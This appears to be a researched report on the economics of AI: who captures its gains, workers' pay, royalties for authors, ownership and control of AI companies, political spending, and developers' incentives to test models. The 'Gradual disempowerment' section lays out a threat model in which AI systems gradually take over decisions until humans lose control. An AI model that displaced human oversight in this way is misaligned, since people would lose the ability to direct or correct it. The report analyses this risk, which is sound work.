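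The question also concerned one person giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might want much more money to give it up if classmates kept using it than if the whole class stopped. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, so their employers may also count some of the value they report.

The survey leaves out what people save when firms that use AI cut their prices. Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* reports that Carreño, an economist at Oregon State University, found lower prices and more new businesses in the fields where generative AI is most useful.

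### Profits of firms that adopt AI

The evidence that deployers earn more is mixed. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply large American companies used AI in each year from 2016 to 2025. The model graded the paragraphs about AI in each company's annual report from 1 to 5. The scores varied across industries in much the same way as government survey data and corporate card spending on AI. By 2025, 11% of the companies had the top score.

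Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling and then rising as scores increased. Technology firms with the lowest score kept an average of 14.4% of revenue as profit. Those that had built AI into particular products but didn't yet stress its financial effects kept 12.4%, and those with the top score kept 17.4%. The dip fits the idea that firms pay to reorganise their work before they benefit. But the top group includes most of the largest technology companies, some of which sell AI or the chips it runs on, so part of the 17.4% may come from supplying AI to others.

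Outside technology, only 19 firms had the top score, too few for a comparison. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. They claim only a correlation, and profitable firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% of firms used AI, but executives mostly reported little effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In another version of the paper (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

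### Whether the gains last once rivals adopt

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread that cost over more sales, so they adopt first and take customers from smaller ones. As AI spreads further, new and smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. With the model set to match current conditions, Firooz and colleagues predict that more adoption will probably make industries less concentrated. The effect on markups, the gap between price and cost, is less clear because it depends on why adoption rises.

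*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, new companies surged in small areas of China that already had more people skilled in AI. This surge accounted for 6% of all new firms in the country by the end of 2024. All of the increase came from small firms, and fewer large ones started up.

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found that adopting older, non-generative AI wasn't associated with a significant increase in market power, whereas firms with AI patents had faster-growing markups, especially in information technology. Its tentative findings on generative AI suggest opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that were already strong.

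A rival's use of AI can even raise a firm's prices. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models an expensive law firm with two kinds of client. Some restrict the use of AI on their matters, and the others are flexible and care more about price. Before the expensive firm adopts AI itself, its margin above cost is

price − cost = 1 / (average price sensitivity of its clients),

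weighted by how much work each group brings.

Suppose the firm loses 0.5% of its restricted work and 2% of its flexible work for each extra dollar an hour it charges. If it has equal amounts of both, the average sensitivity is 1.25% and the margin is $80 an hour. If a cheaper firm that uses AI then takes half of the flexible work, the average falls to 1% and the margin rises to $100. The firm's profit still drops by about 6%, because it has a quarter less work. Clients who restrict AI end up paying more because other clients left. If the expensive firm adopts AI too, its lower costs push its price down and its better service pushes it up.

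Companies that sell software face the same problem on a larger scale, since their customers can now have agents write replacements. By April 2026 many companies' share prices had fallen as generative AI changed their industries, according to PYMNTS's *Generative AI and Competitive Disruption* (2026). A share price can fall long before sales do. Suppose investors expect a software company to make $100 million in profit next year and 5% more each year after that. If they require a 10% return, the company is worth 100 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $2 billion. If they instead expect profits to shrink by 5% a year after next year, it is worth 100 / (0.10 + 0.05) = $667 million, even though next year's profit is the same.

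Society loses less than the shareholders do, because much of their loss is rent that customers would have paid and will now keep. Companies whose products hold years of customers' records, or that customers trust to meet legal rules, should lose less than other companies because they still have those complementary assets.

### How workers share in a firm's rents

When a firm earns a rent, its workers often get part of it. The best evidence comes from patents. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) uses American tax records to compare firms whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose first one it initially rejected. The two groups looked alike before the decision, so later differences probably came from the patent. Most patents are worth little, so the results depend on the fifth of applications that looked most valuable in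 advance.

An allowed patent of that kind raised a firm's surplus, meaning its pay and profits together, by about $12,400 a year per worker. Pay rose by about $3,700 per worker, or roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Workers who were already at the firm when it applied received 61 cents per dollar, and their pay rose by about $7,800 a year, or 11%. The gains went mostly to men and to workers in the top half of the firm's pay scale. Pay for new hires didn't change.

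Kline and colleagues attribute this pattern to how hard each worker is to replace. A firm with a valuable patent loses a lot if an experienced employee leaves. They estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year. The firm therefore pays experienced employees more to stay, but can hire new ones at the market wage. The firms they studied were small, with a median of 17 workers, so the result may not hold at a large company.

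If workers got 30% of what the paperwork program saves, they would share $9,000 a year. But a patent makes experienced workers more valuable to the firm, whereas the program does some of their work. The employee who built the program and knows how to fix it might get a raise, but the people who used to do the paperwork probably would not.

AI can also weaken the position of experienced workers by making what they know available to others. *Labor as Capital* gives the example of customer service, where AI companies ask a client firm for recordings of its best staff and train an assistant to answer as they do. The firm previously had to keep paying those people to use their skill, but once the assistant has learned it, the firm can hire someone cheaper to work with the assistant.

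Workers who understand this may hold back what they know. One remedy is to let each worker own the data about their own work, but *Labor as Capital*, by Cullen, Li and Li, finds that this could leave all workers worse off. Suppose two support agents know the same things and each earns $10,000 a year more than the firm would pay a newcomer. The firm needs recordings from only one of them. Each agent fears that the other will sell, so either may accept a small payment, and both then lose the extra $10,000 a year. If they owned the recordings together, they could refuse any offer below $20,000 a year. Collective ownership gives the best result in the paper's model because workers share what they know and receive part of the gains.

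### Pay since generative AI arrived

The most precise study of pay, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI can easily assist, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to government pay records. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 they could rule out an average effect on pay larger than 2% in either direction, even for daily users and people who reported large gains in productivity. Workers who moved to a new occupation after adopting chatbots saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

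Makridis and Johnston, economists who studied American industries from 2017 to 2024, found a more positive result. They compared industries in the same state that differed in how much of their work AI could affect. By 2024, industries with one standard deviation more exposure had about 10% more output and paid 4.8% more in total wages. Wages are about 60% of output, so the extra wages equaled about 2.9% of output (0.6 × 4.8%), or about 29 cents of each extra dollar. They say the other 71 cents went to profits.

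That is close to what Kline and colleagues found for patents, but the cause is less certain. The extra growth began in 2021, when few firms had tools like ChatGPT and the pandemic was raising demand for many digital services. The two economists attribute the growth to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. They put the fall in labour's share of output at five percentage points, though by their own figures it is a little under three.

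Makridis and Johnston suspect that Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on pay because collective agreements cover most Danish workers and keep wages from adjusting. The study includes some evidence against this explanation. Most workers in the occupations it covers negotiate pay with their employer every year, and the effect was also zero in occupations with flexible pay. Both studies can be right, because an industry's total wage bill rises when it hires more people, even if AI users earn no more than their colleagues.

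American payroll data to June 2026 suggest that workers' losses so far have come from reduced hiring rather than lower pay. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that since November 2022 employment of people aged 22–25 has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the least exposed, leaving the exposed group about 19% behind. Older workers show no such gap, and base pay has changed little, though the data exclude bonuses and shares. The economists don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, which narrows when they account for education. Danish firms that adopted chatbots cut young workers no more than other firms did, which also suggests other causes.

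Employers don't seem to plan to share much of their gains from automation with workers. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that employers who expected larger financial gains from automation didn't plan matching pay rises. It cites an earlier Danish estimate that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains from chatbots reached their wages.

Workers may receive part of the gain as free time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that about half used generative AI for work and that it cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Output barely rose because workers spent most of the saved time on leisure during the working day. They lose this benefit once an employer notices it and asks for more work.

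### What employees own

According to the law firm KJK, employees usually have no legal claim on what they make with AI at work, because the employer owns any copyright and gets most other rights through agreements or company policy. The attorney Aaron Hall says the employer almost certainly also owns the prompts, rules and instruction files that employees write to steer AI tools.

Employees can take their general skill to another job. Someone who has learned to specify and test a paperwork program could join a competitor and have an agent write a new one for $2,000. Writing one used to take a team many months, so people with this skill now have more bargaining power when they threaten to leave. They must not take the old firm's code or confidential records, but the boundary between a trade secret and an employee's own know-how is often unclear.

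### Settlements and licences for authors

Authors have been paid for training material mainly when they could sue or owned a lot of it. The largest payment came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought over books Anthropic had used to develop Claude. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

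The payment equals about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Unlike a royalty, it doesn't depend on what Claude earns, and the agreement covers only past copying. Only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified, so many authors whose books were pirated got nothing.

Under the ruling, a developer that buys a $30 book, scans it and trains on it has done so lawfully and owes the author nothing more. In a case against Meta decided the same week, another judge thought that AI might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and that this could defeat a fair-use defence. The authors in that case lost because they hadn't produced evidence of the harm.

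Some developers pay for licences to get reliable access and avoid lawsuits. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a book for three years, with the same amount going to the publisher. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, had an agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A news company can negotiate because it owns a large archive and adds to it every day. A model trained on millions of books would work just as well without any one of them, so a single author has no such bargaining power.

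### Dividing royalties by contribution

The last book added to a training set is worth almost nothing, even though all the books together are worth a great deal. A rule that paid each author the value lost by removing their work would therefore pay very little. If two authors supplied identical books, removing either one alone would change nothing, so both would get zero.

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using the Shapley value instead. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount they would add on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

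To apply it to a picture that an AI system has made, Wang and colleagues imagine models trained on each possible combination of authors' work. They measure how much more likely each model is to produce the same picture than a model trained only on material free of copyright. They count this in logarithms, so each doubling of the likelihood adds one point. A made-up example has two authors:

| Copyrighted work used in training | Likelihood of the picture, compared with none | Points |
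|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 0 |
| Author A only | 8 times | 3 |
| Author B only | 4 times | 2 |
| Both | 16 times | 4 |

If A joins first, A adds 3 points. If A joins second, A adds 4 − 2 = 2. The average is

A's value = ½ × 3 + ½ × (4 − 2) = 2.5,

and B's is ½ × 2 + ½ × (4 − 3) = 1.5. The two values add up to the full 4 points, so A gets 62.5% of the royalties and B gets 37.5%. If a user pays $1 for the picture and the developer passes on 20 cents, A receives 12.5 cents and B 7.5 cents.

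Wang and colleagues tested this on image models with works by four well-known painters, and the painter whose style the picture resembled got the highest share. When they asked for a logo by a company whose designs weren't in the training set, the four owners' shares came out nearly equal. They present this as a sign of fairness, but it also means owners would split a full royalty on pictures their work did little to produce. Making the total payment depend on the number of points would fix this.

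The calculation needs a separate model for every combination of authors. Two authors need four models, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion. Wang and colleagues suggest sampling the combinations, training the models in steps, and working out shares for only a small fraction of transactions. They think the method suits a handful of large owners best, because a small owner's share would be tiny and mostly noise. Individual authors would need a publisher or collecting society to represent them.

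Authors could also cheat by submitting the same work again under another name. If A does this, the copy adds nothing to the picture, but A is now more likely to join before B. A's combined share rises from 62.5% to 66.7%, and with many copies it approaches 75%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it unsolved.

A more recent proposal by Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, divides the revenue from an image among the owners of the training pictures, the developer of the base model, the person who fine-tuned it and the person who wrote the prompt. It gives less weight to contributions further from the final image, so someone three stages back loses about 20%. The researchers chose these weights to match people's judgements of who deserved what.

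These methods are better at dividing a fixed sum among authors than at setting the sum. Wang and colleagues leave the developer's share for further work, though that share would matter more to most authors than the formula for dividing the rest. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue paid 1% of it to a million authors, they would get an average of $100 a year each.

### Open-source maintainers

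Maintainers of open-source software give their code away, so they lose no fee when a model learns from it. But many earned money because some of the people who visited the project's website to read the instructions bought a paid version, hired the maintainer or donated. A coding agent can install and use the software correctly without its user ever seeing that website.

For example, if a project's website gets a million visits a year and one visitor in 500 buys a $250 add-on, the project takes in $500,000. If use of the software doubles but agents handle 80% of it, the website gets only 400,000 visits and income falls to $200,000.

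Something similar has happened to Tailwind Labs, which makes a popular tool for styling web pages. Its founder said in January 2026 that traffic to the tool's online instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using the tool than ever. The company laid off three of its four engineers.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* finds, in an economic model, that more use of coding agents leads to fewer and worse open-source projects where maintainers earn money only from direct contact with users. Agents make code cheaper to write and maintain, but in the model this doesn't make up for the lost income. The result is weaker for projects that earn money in other ways. A company that sells hosting for its own open-source database still gets paid when an agent sets the database up, and large firms often pay staff to maintain code they depend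 on.

Deployers could pay maintainers directly. A thousand firms that each save $30,000 a year with programs built on the same free library could fund a $500,000 maintenance budget by paying $500 each, less than 2% of their savings. But each firm can use the library whether or not it contributes, so most have little reason to pay until the maintainer stops work.

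## Concentrated ownership and political and economic power

A few companies and their owners collect much of the money that customers pay for AI, which could give them power over people who receive little of it. They could reinvest the money until they own much of the economy, refuse to supply something that others need, or fund election campaigns and lobbyists. Their companies could also pay so much of a country's tax that its government no longer depends on taxes from anyone else. Political spending is on the public record, but it is still only a forecast that AI will let a government do without its citizens' taxes.

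### Who owns AI companies

Ordinary investors could not buy Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange until November 2026, when the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to the Associated Press. Those shares were about 5% of the company, which was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Founders, employees, private investors and business partners held nearly all the rest. Anthropic had raised only about $141 billion before the offering, so most of the rise in its value went to these earlier shareholders.

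In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Outsiders find it hard to judge a company whose value lies in secret technology, and publishing the details would make the technology less valuable. Such a company can therefore get better terms from large private investors who are able to investigate it.

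Pensions and index funds spread ownership of listed companies more widely, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for listed shares.

Suppose AI companies make up a fifth of a stock index and double in value while the other companies' values stay the same. A worker with $50,000 in an index fund gains $10,000, and a family with $50 million in the same fund gains $10 million. Pensions therefore give many people some of the gain but leave most of it with large holders. Savers also have little control over the companies, because fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes.

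### Income and control at Anthropic

Investors who hold Anthropic's shares directly have little control either. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Right to income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Business partners | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
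| E | Employees other than the founders | None | On a few matters |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders belong to | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. If the board had nine seats, the trust would fill at least five, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would decide the rest. Someone who bought every Class A share would still lose any ordinary vote that the founders opposed.

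In Hart's terms, the holders of Class A and N shares have the residual claim, while the founders and the trust have most of the residual control. Many technology founders keep control through shares with extra votes, but those shares usually carry income too, so a founder who sells them gives up both the votes and the income. The Class F share carries no income. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing the 50.1% vote.

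The founders lose that vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, he says, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support.

Anthropic presents the structure as a way to protect its public purpose. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its work affects. Investors who can't replace the directors have less power to push for quick profits. But the same rules leave seven founders and a small group of trustees in charge of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and spreading its shares among millions of pension savers wouldn't change that.

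A business partner doesn't need votes to have influence. Google and Amazon supply computing that Anthropic would struggle to replace.

### Reinvested returns

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right once AI can replace labour.

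In the past, owners who kept investing ran into a shortage of workers. A carpenter with two hammers gets little from a third, so each extra tool earned its owner less than the one before. Workers with better tools also produced more, and their wages rose. The owners' share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%.

If machines could do all the work, extra machines would no longer need extra workers, so returns on machines would hold up as they multiplied. Trammell and Patel expect that the owners' share of income would then approach 100%, making incomes about as unequal as ownership. As an illustration, they suggest an income Gini coefficient of around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

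The wealth gap would then keep widening. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests four-fifths of the income. Another family has $100,000, earns 6% and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8% a year and the second by 3%. After 30 years they are worth about $101 million and $243,000, so the richer family has gone from 100 times the other's wealth to about 415 times.

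Trammell and Patel's account of the past has good evidence behind it. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the American economy. Full automation is a conjecture, and the pay data so far show nothing like it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that people's share of income could rise if they remain necessary for even some important work. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without labour. Such a measure would test the argument better than the share prices of AI companies, which mostly reflect expectations.

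*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) lists several issues that bear on its title question, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters a great deal for AI. A data centre that earns 30% of its value a year but loses 25% to ageing adds only 5% a year to its owner's wealth. Data lose value even faster, so a company can't rely for long on the assets its AI has already made and has to keep making new ones that rivals fail to match.

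Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that property law would survive. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks stable property law is incompatible with an AI that can do everything, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when most farm jobs disappeared. But Trammell and Patel assume that machines would do the new work too, so the farming comparison doesn't refute their argument. Thompson's doubt about property law is harder to dismiss, because if AI made some group strong enough to ignore the courts, controlling the machines would matter more than owning shares in them.

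### Control of inputs that others need

A company can have power over others without owning much of the economy if it controls something they can't replace. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI developers to reach this position. They forecast that companies and governments will replace their workers with AI, and that developers will collect a rent from all economic activity by selling the AI.

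Compute owners are closer to that position today than model developers, because their customers find it harder to switch providers. A developer that cut off a customer would probably lose it to a rival for good, though the customer could still suffer serious disruption if it had built its work around the developer's model.

Open-weight models weaken developers further, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, argued in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* that concentrating AI in a few hands could undermine human rights, and that the remedy is to make AI available to everyone. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

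Compute owners keep their power even when models are open, because they still charge for running them. The companies that publish open models can also stop at any time, which would leave their users with the old version while customers of closed models got better ones.

### Money for politics

Before the November 2026 U.S. midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

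Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First has substantial backing from Anthropic, and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

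*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either side lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

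Lobbying budgets are smaller but growing fast. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

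These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. That was about 0.02% of its revenue. The whole industry's $180 million in political donations equals about 0.01% of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. Wealthy owners therefore have little financial reason to stop spending on politics after a defeat in one election.

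The effects of this spending are harder to show. Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, and that the industry's donations to President Trump's incoming administration gave it influence over policy. But the group campaigns for tighter limits on election money, and an administration might favour an industry without donations. The election results suggest that money can't easily win elections for an unpopular cause.

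But spending can influence politicians without deciding an election. Sledge describes the model that AI donors copied from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and to support friendly ones in both parties. Other politicians may then avoid the subject, which would not show up in vote counts. AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future's general election money went mostly to safe seats, where it could earn the goodwill of candidates who were going to win anyway.

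As long as the richest AI companies disagree about regulation, some of their political spending cancels out. Public First's $15 million for Bores contradicts an activist's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The companies would have much more influence on questions where their interests coincide, such as taxes on AI companies.

### Governments that don't need workers' taxes

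Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than others. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from such resources a rentier state. Its rulers can sell oil without educating anyone beyond the few people who extract it.

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. Schools, roads and fair courts increase government revenue by making workers more productive. If AI did the work instead, a government would collect its money from AI companies and would earn nothing by educating its citizens. Employers would have no reason to pay people.

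Drago and Laine say the "intelligence curse" will be taking hold when governments' revenues look more like those of resource states. By that test, it hasn't started. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

A government with few taxpayers also has less power to bargain with each of them. Suppose ten equally large AI companies pay 2% of a government's revenue. If one threatens to move abroad, the government risks losing 0.2% of its revenue and can refuse to give in. If the ten pay 40%, it risks losing 4%, which may be more than it spends on its police. The problem could be worse with AI than with oil, because governments often own their oil fields, which can't be moved, while AI companies are private and can build their next data centre in another country.

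### Resource-rich states that didn't neglect their people

The evidence from oil states, much of which Drago and Laine report, is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little above $8,000 a year. Each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt, as the Gulf monarchies did, spend on welfare to stay in power. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from rulers enriched by AI, who could detect most threats early and might use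 autonomous drones against an uprising.

A 2019 study found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Many countries with large AI companies or data centres would also start out as democracies.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. This objection weakens the case for both the curse and Norway's remedy. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs educated workers to produce that revenue. Its example shows that a democracy can handle large resource rents, but not what happens when the government no longer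 needs its people's work. None of Drago and Laine's examples combines an established democracy with almost complete dependence on a resource.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. People could have power over a government because they are able to do great damage, even if nobody needs their work. They hope for a system that gives citizens enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare it to exercise, which people now have to arrange deliberately because their jobs no longer keep them fit. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because a population that could release engineered viruses would endanger everyone.

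### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry that powerful people could stop needing everyone else. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the powerful could lose control as well. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without people. Consumers do about 70% of the spending in the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of its income for over a century. Governments need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and officials, who can use their judgement when a rule would produce an absurd result.

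AI could remove these checks one at a time without anyone planning it. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may outcompete one that waits for a manager's approval, so the cautious firm would have to copy it or shrink. After enough of these decisions, shareholders would still own the companies but might not understand or direct what they do. Trammell and Patel, by contrast, expect owners to keep control of their capital and pass it on.

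Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society would correct problems in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing policy to increase them further, as tobacco companies did for decades. Government payments would replace displaced workers' lost wages, but people who live on those payments have less leverage over the government.

Each step of the mechanism is plausible, and parts of it have historical precedents, but how far it would go is a guess. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would help settle this, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. National accounts don't yet record AI's share of GDP, and measuring its role in corporate decisions would need surveys of how boards and managers work.

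*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose power. Recent progress in AI makes the first assumption look reasonable. The weaker assumption is that companies, courts and governments will hand over their decisions nearly as fast as the technology allows.

### How fast institutions change

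Kapoor and colleagues, who are founding a research organisation to study this question, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of AI's effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and cite slow clinical trials as one example. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform.

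If they are right, a government won't suddenly be able to do without its workers' taxes. Voters and courts would have years to respond, and elections would continue while most people still had jobs. Wages would also keep paying for the pensions through which many people own shares.

Slow adoption of AI gives less protection against political spending, because much of the donors' wealth depends on what investors expect. Investors valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars while AI's measured effect on national productivity was still small. If investors have expected too much, share prices will fall and the donors will be poorer, but any laws they had already helped to pass would remain in force until repealed.

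## How ownership changes the incentive to accept oversight

The owners of a valuable AI model benefit from oversight, such as outside tests or an official power to stop a release, because it lowers the chance of an accident they would have to pay for. But oversight takes time, and they lose rent for each week of delay. How much oversight they accept willingly should therefore depend on how much rent is at stake and how much of the harm from an accident they would bear.

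### How long a developer would choose to test

Suppose a new model could cause $10 billion of harm. The chance of that is 4% if the developer releases it untested, and it shrinks by about 22% with each week of testing:

expected harm after t weeks = $10 billion × 4% × e^(−t/4)

Without testing, the expected harm is $400 million. The first week of testing removes $88 million of it, the sixth removes $25 million and the seventh slightly less than $20 million. A developer that would bear all the harm, and that loses $20 million of rent for each week it waits, therefore stops during the seventh week. In general, it tests until the value of lower risk to itself equals the rent it loses by waiting, which happens at

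t = 4 × ln(100 × s / c).

Here s is the share of the harm the developer bears and c is the rent it loses each week, in millions of dollars. If 100 × s is no larger than c, the developer doesn't test at all.

| Rent lost per week | Share of harm the developer bears | Weeks of testing | Chance of harm at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | All | 6.4 | 0.8% |
| $50 million | All | 2.8 | 2% |
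| $20 million | Half | 3.7 | 1.6% |
| $20 million | A fifth | 0 | 4% |

A developer that bears all the harm from its model may test for too long, because it doesn't count what customers lose while they wait. Suppose the model would bring the developer $20 million a week in rent and its customers another $30 million in value. Each week of testing then costs $50 million in total, and 2.8 weeks would be best overall. A developer that counted only its own rent would test for more than twice as long. Customers usually get most of the value of an innovation, so full liability could make developers too cautious about ordinary products. When the harm falls mainly on other people, developers test too little.

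Reputation can make up some of the difference. If an accident would make a developer pay $2 billion, a fifth of the harm, and also lose $3 billion of future business, its total loss would equal half the harm, and it would test for 3.7 weeks. Reputation has this effect only if people can trace the accident to the developer.

If a developer has no close rival, waiting only postpones its rent. If the rent is worth $1 billion in all, a week's delay costs about $1.8 million in interest at 10% a year, and the formula gives 16 weeks of testing. If rivals can take its customers during the wait, each week could cost ten times as much. Testing also does nothing about the danger from a rival's model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. It says each company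 is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Employees can discourage AI companies from rushing, both by choosing where to work and by leaving. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company for some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this usually does good, but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Employees who own shares have a reason to stay quiet, though, since a delay may lower the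 value of their holdings.

### Faults in assets that already exist

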